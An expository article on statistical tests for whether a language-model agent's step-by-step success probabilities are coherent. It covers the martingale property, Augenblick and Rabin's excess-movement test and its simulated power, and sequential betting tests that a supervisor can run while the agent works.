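# Testing an AI agent's running beliefs for coherence without knowing the truth

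## Running beliefs and the rule a coherent reasoner obeys

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps. It might run a search or some code, read the result and choose the next action. Long tasks take dozens of steps, and whoever set the task would like to know how it is going. One way to find out, which takes little extra computation, is to have the agent state a probability of success at every step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with agents that played text games and shopped in a simulated web store. With each action, the agent wrote a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole episode would succeed.

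An agent's belief path is the series of probabilities it reports for one question over time. "Belief" is a loose term here, as it is in *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models revise their beliefs. The paper deliberately uses the word to mean the confidence a model expresses, and leaves open what the model internally believes.

The usual way to grade a probability is to wait for the outcome and compare the two. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An agent that gave itself a 0.8 chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Hathidara could compute this score for every step, but only after the episode had ended and each step had been assigned the episode's result. A supervisor has to decide whether to let the agent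 continue while it is still working, before there is an outcome to score against. Forecasts of world events can take years to score. Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, published one set of questions that resolves only in 2028.

An agent's stated confidence halfway through a run also says little about whether the run will succeed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models answer hard research questions with up to 80 tool calls each, and collected a confidence score at every step. At the last step, a successful run had a higher score than a failed one 85% of the time. At the halfway point, this was true at most 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In one run, the scores were 70, 65, 60, 55, 85, 90, 95. These don't quite form a belief path, because the early scores rate a line of search that the agent later dropped.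 The tests below need every report in a run to be about the same question.

A supervisor can look at how the numbers change on such a question, because a coherent reasoner's numbers have to change in a particular way whatever the answer turns out to be.

### Why the average next belief equals the present one

A Bayesian reasoner starts from prior probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Suppose an agent has written a patch for a bug and gives it a 0.6 chance of being correct. The agent is about to run a test that a correct patch passes 90% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time. It should expect a pass with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. After a pass, Bayes' rule raises its belief that the patch is correct to 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82. After a failure, the belief drops to 0.06/0.34, or about 0.18. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the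 probabilities of a pass and a failure, is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6, the agent's original belief.

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. If A is the claim and s is a piece of evidence, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as P(A | s) = P(A and s) / P(s). The average new belief over everything the agent might see is the sum of each new belief multiplied by P(s). The P(s) cancels, which leaves the sum of P(A and s) over every possible s, and that sum is P(A).

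A coherent reasoner's beliefs have the martingale property, which means that the average of its possible next beliefs, given what it knows now, equals its present belief. An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. The property restricts only the direction of change, so the agent cannot foresee whether its belief will go up or down, but it may foresee the size of the change. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that an agent that has seen most of the data can foresee that its next change will be small.

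*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out the converse. For any distribution of next beliefs that averages to the present belief, some possible evidence would have led a Bayesian reasoner to exactly that distribution. So for a single step, someone who sees the beliefs but not the evidence can test only whether the next beliefs average to the present one.

The average covers everything that might happen, so it is easy to misapply the rule by sorting runs by outcome, which the agent did not know at the time. Li and colleagues found that final confidence was 15 points higher than its earlier level in runs that ended correctly and 6 points lower in runs that ended wrongly. Neither figure shows that the agents were incoherent, because a coherent reasoner's beliefs also tend to rise when the claim is true and fall when it is false.

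Observed beliefs must average to the prior only if the reasoner is right about how often each kind of evidence turns up. The calculation for the patch weighted passes and failures by the agent's own probabilities, 66% and 34%. If the test suite has a fault and passes everything, the agent goes from 0.6 to 0.82 on every bug. An observer sees its beliefs rise every time, even though the agent applied Bayes' rule correctly. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proved that for a yes-or-no question and a prior strictly between 0 and 1, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule under some mistaken model of the evidence. He et al. cite Molavi for the view that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality, but the theorem does not support a claim that strong. In a later version, *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) doubts that anyone can test Bayesian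 updating at all in many settings.

An agent that fails the test may be updating badly or misunderstanding its evidence, so failure alone does not show that it broke Bayes' rule. The result is still useful to a supervisor, who would also want to catch an agent that misunderstands its evidence, such as one that keeps trusting a broken test suite.

### Movement and uncertainty

Drift is one symptom of incoherence. Another is changing one's mind too much, and measuring that requires a standard for how much change is right. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a standard based on two simple quantities.

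Movement is the sum of squared changes along a belief path. For a yes-or-no question, a reasoner that assigns probability p to "yes" has uncertainty p(1 − p), which is zero when it is sure either way and largest, 0.25, at p = 0.5. Uncertainty reduction over a stretch of the path is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a Bayesian reasoner, average movement equals average uncertainty reduction over any stretch and for any kind of evidence.

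Their smallest example tracks the belief that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, will both land heads. The belief starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 1/2, and the second toss then moves it to 1 or 0. If the first coin lands tails, the belief falls to 0 and stays there.

| Coins | Belief path | Movement | Movement minus uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
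| heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 | +1/8 |
| heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 | +1/8 |
| tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 | −1/8 |
| tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 | −1/8 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 12/16 divided by 4, or 3/16. The starting uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, also 3/16. These are resolving paths, meaning that they end at 0 or 1 because the answer becomes known, so each removes all of the starting uncertainty. Other evidence about a claim with a prior of 1/4 would give different paths with different movements, but the average would still be 3/16 if the evidence eventually settled the question.

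The last column shows the excess movement, which is movement minus uncertainty reduction. It averages to zero, but no single path in the table has an excess of zero. One ordinary path proves little, so the tests normally pool many paths. To compare results across settings, Augenblick and Rabin also divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction. This ratio, called normalised excess movement, is 1 for a coherent reasoner, and a value of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

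The changes must be squared because the sum of absolute changes can grow without limit, even for a perfectly Bayesian reasoner, if the reasoner takes in evidence in very small steps. The equality does not depend on how often the agent is asked. If a supervisor asks a Bayesian agent only at every other step, the path has fewer changes, but the two averages still agree because each change reflects two steps' worth of evidence.

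### One equation, many tests

The equality between movement and uncertainty reduction is a special case of something more general. Let p be the present belief, p′ the next one, and f any quantity computed from the path up to now. Then, for a Bayesian reasoner,

average of f × (p′ − p) = 0.

The proof follows from the martingale property. At any given moment, f is already a fixed number and p′ − p averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. Since this holds at every moment, it holds for all the moments pooled together. Each choice of f gives a test that is sensitive to a different kind of predictable change.

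The simplest choice is a constant, such as f = 1. The test then checks whether beliefs drift in one direction on average. An agent whose confidence in success keeps rising on task after task, whatever it finds, will fail the test.

Setting f = 2p − 1 gives the test for excess movement. Over one step, movement minus uncertainty reduction is (p′ − p)² − p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′), which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′). The last factor is the fall in belief, so the sign is the reverse of that in the general equation. Excess movement measures reversion towards 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty. It is positive when beliefs above 0.5 tend to fall and beliefs below 0.5 tend to rise, and negative when beliefs move towards the extremes faster than they should. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues is closely related. It is the slope from a regression of the change in belief on the belief before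 the change, and it is zero for a Bayesian reasoner.

When p = 0.5, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so the next update has no effect on the test. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a reasoner who always moves from 1/2 to 3/4. This move is entirely predictable, yet its excess movement is exactly zero. The test with constant f would detect it. The problem matters in practice for agents. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a forecasting agent logs its probability at each research step, and five separate runs on one question all start at 0.5 before they diverge. The first update in each run, often the largest, therefore adds nothing to excess movement.

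The remaining choice is the previous change, p minus the belief before it. If the average product is positive, changes tend to continue in the same direction (momentum), as when an agent takes in news gradually. If it is negative, changes tend to reverse, as when an agent overreacts to a headline and corrects itself at the next step. This test depends on timing in a way that excess movement does not, because it looks for a reversal exactly one report later, and the person asking decides what counts as one report.

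Augenblick and Rabin chose 2p − 1 because it works well for detecting several well-known human biases and because the result is easy to interpret. They support the first reason with simulations of how often each test detects a biased reasoner. They do not claim that 2p − 1 is the best choice for every fault.

### Coherence, calibration, accuracy and honesty

Coherence, calibration, accuracy and honesty are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. A reasoner is coherent if its probabilities are consistent with one another, both at a given time and as they change. It is calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities. It is accurate if its probabilities are close to the outcomes. It is honest if it reports what it believes.

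Most coherence checks on language models compare answers given at one time. In Paleka and Sudhir's example, a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, so a trader could profit from it whoever wins. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise equates incoherence with being open to a set of bets that is sure to lose. The belief-path tests check coherence over time. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also studies this, and explicitly separates it from performance and calibration.

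A reasoner can be calibrated and still be incoherent, because calibration compares each belief with the outcome separately and ignores how the beliefs change over time. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who forgets everything except the latest signal. Suppose each day's signal is right three times in four, and the two answers started out equally likely. This person reports 75% or 25% every day and is calibrated, since three quarters of the claims given 75% are true. But the reports keep flipping between the two values as new signals arrive, while uncertainty stays at 3/16. Movement therefore grows without limit, while uncertainty reduction is zero.

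Conversely, a reasoner that knows nothing can easily pass. An agent that always reports 0.5 passes because its movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. An agent that overlooks half its evidence but handles the rest correctly also passes.

Honesty is also distinct from coherence. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the truth, so a model can know the facts and still lie about them. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes the same distinction between honesty and truthfulness. A belief-path test checks only the probabilities an agent reports, even if the agent holds different ones.

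### From stock prices to beliefs

Economists were the first to apply this kind of reasoning, and they applied it to share prices. *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (Shiller, 1981) starts from the theory that a share's price is the best available forecast of the dividends it will pay, discounted to their present value. The error of a best forecast cannot be correlated with the forecast, because a forecaster could use the correlation to improve it. The variance of the quantity being forecast therefore equals the variance of the forecast plus the variance of the error, so a best forecast cannot vary more than the quantity it forecasts.

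Shiller compared stock prices with the value that later dividends would have justified. For the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979, the standard deviation of prices was 50.1 and that of the justified value was 9.0. For a version of the Dow Jones from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Shiller estimated that prices were five to thirteen times too volatile. The theory assumes a constant discount rate, so changes in expected real interest rates could explain the excess. But in the longer series, those rates would have had to range from about −4% to 13.5%, which Shiller thought was far too much. Forty years later, *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* (Anghel and Caraiani, 2021) again found excess volatility, but less of it.

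Shiller's test requires a century of dividends and a theory of how markets set prices. Augenblick and Rabin, in a paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021, avoid both requirements by testing stated probabilities directly. This works because a probability p determines the variance of an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, which is p(1 − p), whereas an expected value alone doesn't determine the variance of the quantity being forecast. A forecast that bounces a hundred times between 0.01 and 0.99 is almost certainly incoherent if it is a probability, but it can be entirely reasonable if it is the expected value of a quantity that might turn out to be ten billion or minus ten billion. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that the equality was not new. Mertens and Zamir had noted it in a footnote to a 1977 paper on the mathematics of bounded martingales, but as far as Augenblick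 and Rabin knew, nobody had used it to test whether a reasoner's beliefs were rational.

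## How the excess-movement test performs on simulated reasoners

Augenblick and Rabin measured how well the excess-movement test catches incoherent reasoners by simulating reasoners with known faults. They gave each reasoner a rule for revising its beliefs, fed it random evidence, and counted how often the test flagged it. The test is derived from a short piece of algebra, which also yields cruder checks that work on a single belief path.

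### From one step to a whole path

When a belief moves from p to p′, its excess movement simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′) as follows:

(p′ − p)² − p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)

= p′² − 2pp′ + p² − p + p² + p′ − p′²

= 2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′

= (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The two p′² terms cancel, so the next belief appears only to the first power. The average of the expression therefore depends on the evidence only through the average next belief. For a Bayesian reasoner, the average next belief is p, so one-step excess movement averages zero.

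Summing the movements over several steps cancels the uncertainties in the middle of the path, because each one ends one step and begins the next. Only the uncertainties at the start and end remain. A resolving path ends with no uncertainty, so its expected movement equals its starting uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the first belief.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a candidate who wins an election by avoiding gaffes. Suppose three days are left, each with a 1/2 chance of a gaffe, and any gaffe loses the race. An observer's belief in a win starts at 1/8 and doubles with every safe day, to 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. A gaffe sends it to 0. Movement is 1/64 if the gaffe comes on the first day, 5/64 if it comes on the second, and 21/64 if it comes on the third or never. These outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the expected movement is 7/64, which equals 1/8 × 7/8.

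Now suppose the observer learns the result all at once. The belief jumps to 1 with probability 1/8, a movement of 49/64, and otherwise drops to 0, a movement of 1/64. The expected movement is again 7/64, even though the news arrives in a completely different way.

The equality also holds from any point onwards, so a supervisor can start watching an agent halfway through a task without knowing what happened before. After one safe day, for example, the belief is 1/4 and the expected movement still to come is 3/16. If the question has more than two possible answers, such as which of five files contains a bug, the supervisor can compute movement and uncertainty for each answer and add up each quantity across the answers. Total movement and total uncertainty must still match on average.

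### What a single path can show

Movement is never negative, so it cannot often be far above its average. For example, a coherent reasoner's expected movement is 0.25 on a resolving path that starts at 0.5. If more than 5% of such paths had a movement of 5 or more, those paths alone would push the average above 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A coherent reasoner's movement therefore reaches 5 on at most 5% of these paths. This is Markov's inequality, and for other starting beliefs the 5% cutoff is the starting uncertainty divided by 0.05.

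A movement of 5 is very large, and Augenblick and Rabin lower the cutoff by also limiting the variance of total movement. The square of total movement is the sum of two parts. The first is the sum of the squared movements of the single steps. Each step's movement is at most 1, so this part averages at most u, the starting uncertainty. The second is twice the sum of each step's movement multiplied by all the movement that follows it. The expected movement still to come is never more than 0.25, whatever has happened so far, so this part averages at most u/2. Together these bounds limit the variance to u(1.5 − u), which is 0.3125 for a path that starts at 0.5. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality then gives a 5% cutoff of 0.25 + √0.3125 × √19, or about 2.69. For a path that starts at 0.1, the same calculation lowers the cutoff from 1.8 to 1.64.

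Even a threshold of 2.69 is too cautious. Augenblick and Rabin lower it to less than 2.065 with a longer proof, and their numerical search suggests that the true value is about 1.31. All these thresholds allow for the worst possible evidence. When the evidence is a long series of signals that are each right three times in four, only 5% of coherent paths have a movement above about 0.65, and only 0.2% reach 1.31. A supervisor who waits for 2.69 in that setting will miss much of the incoherence.

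The supervisor can compare movement with the cutoff after every report, before the task is finished, without raising the false-alarm rate. Movement can only accumulate, so a path that has passed the cutoff will still be past it when the answer comes in.

No such cutoff exists for too little movement. Suppose the candidate now has 100 days to go and an even chance of getting through them without a gaffe, which makes the daily risk about 0.7%. On the winning path, the observer's belief rises from 0.5 to 1 in a hundred small steps, and the total movement is about 0.0026, roughly a hundredth of the expected 0.25. A coherent observer will see this path half the time. The other half of the time, a gaffe drops the belief to zero in one large step, and these paths bring the average up to 0.25. With more days, the movement on the winning path gets arbitrarily close to zero, but the path still occurs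 half the time, so low movement on a single path cannot justify rejecting coherence at the 5% level.

An agent on a long task in which nothing goes wrong may be in the same position as this observer. Its confidence rises smoothly, but nobody can tell from that one run whether its confidence was responding properly to each hazard it got past or would have risen regardless. The difference would show only in runs where something did go wrong.

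### Pooling many paths

Testing several paths together can give a lower limit on total movement. For 200 independent resolving paths that start at 0.5, the expected total is 50, and by the worst-case argument the actual total falls between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. That range is too wide to be very useful, and with 20 paths there is still no lower limit.

Augenblick and Rabin's main test gives up the worst-case guarantee and relies on a normal approximation. The observer computes the excess movement of every step in the data, takes the average x̄ and the standard deviation s over all n steps, and forms

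Z = √n × x̄ / s.

If the reasoner is coherent and there is enough data, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects coherence at the 5% level when Z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. The steps can come from different questions, with different starting beliefs and kinds of evidence, and the questions don't have to be resolved.

It is harder to know how much data is enough for this test than for most statistics. In the earlier example of the candidate who gets through 100 days, every step after the first has a small negative excess movement, because the belief is above 0.5 and rising. The steps are so alike that their standard deviation is also small, which makes Z about −12.7. Interpreted naively, this would be overwhelming evidence against an observer who did everything right. Dividing the same campaign into 10,000 steps would make Z about ten times larger in magnitude.

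Z would be the same if every excess movement in the data were a thousand times smaller, which is a problem because the size of movements matters a great deal for beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin describe a second race, in which two candidates take turns to speak and the first to make a gaffe loses. If the chance of a gaffe is 1 in 1,000 per turn, a coherent observer's belief flips between 999/1999 and 1000/1999 with each turn. The flipping lasts for a hundred turns more than 90% of the time. A test for reversals that ignores their size would reject coherence after a hundred of these perfect reversals, just as it would for a belief that bounced between 0.01 and 0.99.

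To limit false alarms, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. They chose this threshold by simulation. They generated more than 300,000 mixtures of step distributions that a coherent reasoner could produce, drew 1,000 samples from each, and checked how often a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% wrongly rejected coherence. With a minimum total movement of 1, the actual rate stayed below 10% for 90% of the mixtures. With a minimum of 3, that was true for 97%, and the improvement seemed to level off. They call the choice of 3 arbitrary, and a few extreme mixtures still gave many false alarms when total movement was above 5.

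For resolving paths, the supervisor can apply the rule before collecting any beliefs by adding up the starting uncertainties. Twelve tasks on which the agent starts at 0.5 have an uncertainty of 0.25 each, which gives an expected movement of 3. If the agent starts at 0.9, the uncertainty is only 0.09 per task, so it takes 34 tasks to reach the same total.

### Four faults and the sign each one produces

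The simulated reasoners follow a simple model, which is easiest to write in odds. The odds of a claim are p/(1 − p), so a belief of 1/5 means odds of 1/4. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Augenblick and Rabin add an exponent to each factor:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

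A Bayesian reasoner has α = β = 1. A reasoner with β above 1 overreacts to evidence, and one with β below 1 underreacts. A reasoner with α below 1 partly forgets what it already believed, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. One with α above 1 treats its existing lean as stronger than it is, a form of entrenchment that Augenblick and Rabin call confirmation bias.

The worked example starts with a belief of 1/5 and a signal that is right 80% of the time, so a "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 and a "no" divides them by 4. If the belief of 1/5 is correct, the probability of a "yes" is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The average next belief and the excess movement can be calculated from these numbers.

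| Reasoner | After "yes" | After "no" | Average next belief | Average excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1/2 | 1/17 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 4/5 | 1/65 | 0.266 | +0.040 |
| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.182 | −0.011 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 2/3 | 1/9 | 0.289 | +0.053 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 1/5 | 1/65 | 0.074 | −0.075 |

Base-rate neglect has a positive sign because the reasoner updates as if its starting belief had been closer to 0.5, which moves both possible next beliefs toward 0.5. Confirmation bias has a negative sign because it moves them away from 0.5. Overreaction exaggerates good and bad news alike, but its sign is positive here because a belief of 0.2 has more room to move up than down. The surprising "yes" takes the overreactor to 0.8 instead of the Bayesian's 0.5, while the expected "no" takes it to 0.015 instead of 0.06.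 As a result, the overreactor's average next belief is too close to 0.5.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that these signs hold for a single signal of any strength and any correct starting belief other than 0.5. A long series of signals is harder to analyse because errors from earlier updates distort the belief that enters the next update. For a series that starts at 0.5, they prove the signs for any degree of overreaction or underreaction, but only for strong versions of the other two faults. These are confirmation bias with α above 2 and base-rate neglect with α below a limit that falls from 0.40 for weak signals to 0.18 for strong ones. Their simulations suggest that milder cases behave the same way.

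The size of the effect depends on the fault. With 20 signals that are right 75% of the time, followed by the answer, normalised excess movement happens to track β closely, at 0.84 for β = 0.85 and 1.16 for β = 1.15. It is far more sensitive to forgetting, reaching 1.14 for α = 0.95, 1.66 for α = 0.85 and 2.44 for α = 0.75. Confirmation bias has a much smaller effect, giving 0.92, 0.87 and 0.90 for α = 1.05, 1.15 and 1.25.

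The last of those values goes back up towards 1 because a reasoner that has become nearly certain without enough evidence is sometimes wrong, and learning the answer then moves its belief a long way. For example, a reasoner might start at 0.5, see one signal that is right 75% of the time, move to 0.75 in the direction of the signal, and then go on to complete certainty with no further evidence. Its movement is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 and its uncertainty falls by 0.25, so the excess is −0.125. When it learns the answer, its belief has to cross the whole scale in the quarter of cases where it was wrong. This adds 0.25 to average movement and nothing to uncertainty reduction, so the excess becomes +0.125. The same reasoner therefore appears to move too little if the path stops before the answer and too much if the answer is included, so it makes sense to compute the statistic both ways.

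The sign of excess movement alone cannot separate overreaction from base-rate neglect, or underreaction from confirmation bias. Augenblick and Rabin show that measuring movement and uncertainty reduction separately can, if we know what a Bayesian would have believed on the same evidence. An overreactor has more movement and more uncertainty reduction than the Bayesian. A reasoner with base-rate neglect eventually has more movement but less uncertainty reduction, because it keeps changing its mind and never becomes sure. This comparison requires a setting where the experimenter controls the evidence, such as a laboratory task, so it gives up the test's main attraction, which is that it works without knowing what a Bayesian would have believed.

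Opposite faults can also cancel when an observer pools paths. This could easily happen in practice, since Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. A dataset that mixes weak and strong evidence could therefore score close to 1 even if almost none of its updates were coherent.

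### Power and false alarms

In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin measured the test's power, meaning the chance that it flags a reasoner that has the fault. Each simulated path started at 0.5 and ran for 100 signals that were right 75% of the time. They drew 100,000 samples of 10, 30 and 100 paths and set every test to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. For comparison, they also ran the tests for simple drift and for autocorrelation (momentum or reversal). Each cell below lists the share of samples flagged with 10, 30 and 100 paths.

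| Fault | Excess movement | Autocorrelation | Simple drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 0.10, 0.23, 0.62 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.14 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 0.13, 0.25, 0.63 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.14 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.08 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 0.09, 0.25, 0.70 | 0.07, 0.10, 0.24 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 0.38, 0.76, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.43, 0.87 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
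| Wrong starting belief (0.6) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.11, 0.20, 0.52 |

The excess-movement test has more power than both rival tests to detect the four faults of updating at every sample size, often by a wide margin, but its absolute power is still modest. With ten paths, it flags a mild overreactor 10% of the time and a coherent reasoner about 6% of the time. With 100 paths, it still misses more than a third of mild overreactors. A supervisor needs hundreds of tasks to check an agent for faults this mild, though cruder faults would show up in fewer.

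The comparison also somewhat favours the excess-movement test, because the four faults of updating represent common psychological biases that Augenblick and Rabin expected it to detect well. They acknowledge that other tests would do better on other faults, and that an autocorrelation test would probably be better at detecting an overreaction that the reasoner soon corrects.

The test almost completely misses the fault in the last row, where the reasoner updates perfectly but starts at 0.6 when the right belief is 0.5. Its beliefs therefore tend to fall. A fall counts as excess movement while the belief is above 0.5 and as a shortfall once it is below 0.5, so the two roughly cancel. The drift test adds up all the falls and detects the fault in 52% of samples of 100 paths. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than about bad starting points may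 welcome the blind spot. A supervisor of agents would probably disagree, since a natural worry is that an agent begins every task too sure of success. Running the drift test as well requires nothing extra, as long as "yes" means the same kind of thing on every task.

False alarms stayed near 5% in most simulations. But when each signal was right 95% of the time, the excess-movement test flagged a coherent reasoner in 35% of samples of ten paths, 15% of samples of 30, and 5% of samples of 100. The autocorrelation test had similar false-alarm rates of 37%, 13% and 7%. The drift test's rate stayed at 5% throughout.

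Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the 35%. After one such signal, the belief is at 0.95 or 0.05. About 90.5% of the time, the next signal agrees with the belief and makes it more extreme, for an excess movement of about −0.04. The other 9.5% of the time, the signal disagrees and the belief returns to 0.5, for an excess of about +0.41. These balance on average, but the chance that all ten paths in a sample avoid a disagreement is 0.905¹⁰, or 37%. Such a sample contains only reasoners who grew confident with little movement. This is the gaffe problem on a smaller scale, since the sample lacks the rare large step that would have offset the negative excesses.

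The rule of 3 only partly prevents excess false alarms. Ten paths starting at 0.5 have a total expected movement of 2.5, so the rule would usually exclude the worst case. Thirty paths have a total expected movement of 7.5, well above the limit, but their false-alarm rate was still three times the nominal rate. An agent whose tasks tend to be settled by one or two observations, such as whether a test suite passes, needs a larger sample than the rule implies.

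Standard time-series tests do much worse on beliefs. With 100 coherent paths and signals that were right 75% of the time, a plain correlation test wrongly rejected in 67% of samples. The Ljung–Box and Box–Pierce tests, which cover several earlier changes together, wrongly rejected in every sample. These tests assume that the spread of changes stays roughly constant, but beliefs change a lot near 0.5 and very little near 0 and 1. The autocorrelation test in the table corrects for this.

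### Betting against an agent while it works

The Z test assumes that the observer decides how much data to collect before looking at it. A supervisor watching an agent live would want to recompute Z after every report and step in the first time it passes 1.96. Each check is then another chance to flag a coherent agent by mistake, and over a long enough run this will happen. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) write in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that statisticians have criticized this practice since the 1940s. They quote Frank Anscombe's name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and survey methods that let the observer look at the data as often as they like.

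The methods treat a test as a bet. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) gives the example of someone who doubts a weather forecaster, starts with $1, and bets each day against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds, never risking more than the money in hand. No strategy can be expected to make money if the forecasts are sound, so turning the $1 into $1,000 after a year or two is convincing evidence against them.

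The same game works on a belief path. The supervisor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each report, the supervisor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1, positive to bet that the belief will rise and negative to bet that it will fall. When the report arrives, the supervisor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (next belief − present belief).

A belief cannot change by more than 1, so the wealth never becomes negative. A coherent agent's belief changes by zero on average, given everything known beforehand, and λ is fixed before the report comes in. The factor therefore averages 1, and so does the wealth at every later step.

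If the supervisor stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20, the average wealth still cannot exceed 1. If more than 5% of coherent paths took the wealth to 20, those paths alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. So on a coherent path, the wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however long the task runs and however often the supervisor looks. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. The reasoning is the same as for the cutoff of 5, with wealth in place of movement. The guarantee doesn't rely on a normal approximation, so it needs neither a minimum sample size nor a rule of 3.

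Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that every fair game of this kind can be written as a product of such factors, so choosing a test means choosing the stakes. The stake can depend on anything in the path so far, so each multiplier f in the general equation for Bayesian beliefs can serve as a betting rule. A constant stake λ is a bet on drift. Setting λ = 1 − 2p is a bet that the belief will move back towards 0.5, and it makes the factor exactly 1 plus the excess movement of the step.

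Suppose an agent's belief starts at 0.5, moves to 0.6, and then keeps swinging between 0.6 and 0.4. Each swing adds 0.04 to the total movement, which passes the cutoff of 2.69 after about 67 swings. A supervisor who had decided beforehand to bet on reversals, with λ of size 1, would multiply their wealth by 1.2 at every swing. The alarm would sound after 17 swings, when wealth first exceeds 20 times its starting value (1.2¹⁶ is 18.5 and 1.2¹⁷ is 22.2). With the smaller stake λ = 1 − 2p, wealth grows by 4% a swing and the alarm sounds after 77 swings.

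The figure of 17 swings assumes a good guess about the agent's fault. If the agent's changes had tended to continue, the same bets would have lost money. Shafer insists that the bettor declare each bet before its outcome, so the supervisor can't choose the stake after seeing the pattern. A supervisor who is unsure of the fault can put half the initial wealth into bets on reversals and half into bets on continuation. The half on reversals then has to grow 40-fold, which takes 21 swings instead of 17. Ramdas and colleagues note that an average of fair bets is itself a fair bet, even when the bets depend on one another, as long as the bettor fixes the weights in advance. The same averaging works for an agent that reports on several related questions at once.

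Waudby-Smith and Ramdas allow larger stakes, using any λ that cannot make the wealth negative. With λ of size 2, the swinging agent would trigger the alarm after nine swings. At the extreme, the bettor stakes everything on one outcome and can go broke. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and rule it out because wealth can never recover from zero, however strong the later evidence. The bettor must also not add new money after losses. In the slides for *Testing by Betting*, Shafer (2020) shows that a bettor who bets more when behind can appear to beat sound probabilities, and therefore requires the bettor to fix the total amount at risk at the start.

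Betting does not overcome the limits of testing a single quiet path. In the earlier example, where the candidate survives 100 days and the observer's belief creeps from 0.5 to 1, a supervisor who bets on a rise every day with λ = 1 ends with a wealth of about 1.65. Even the largest stakes that could never leave the bettor in debt would only double the money, which is appropriate because a coherent observer sees this path half the time. Betting also accounts for the size of the belief's movements, which Z does not. In the race where the belief flips between 999/1999 and 1000/1999, a bet on reversals with λ of size 1 earns 0.05% a turn and needs about 6,000 turns to reach a wealth of 20. The two candidates have only about a 0.25% chance of lasting that long without a gaffe.

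If the tasks are independent, the supervisor can catch faults that show only slightly on each one by carrying the wealth from one task to the next. The excess-movement test misses the reasoner who always moves from 1/2 to 3/4, but a constant bet on a rise with λ = 1 earns 25% on each task, and the wealth passes 20 on the fourteenth. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer writes that multiplying the money by 5 "might merit attention" and that a factor of 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive, so 20 need not be the only threshold. A supervisor could look more closely at an agent at the lower level and halt it at a higher one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies this kind of sequential bet to language models, but it tests for changes in behaviour and does not use belief paths.

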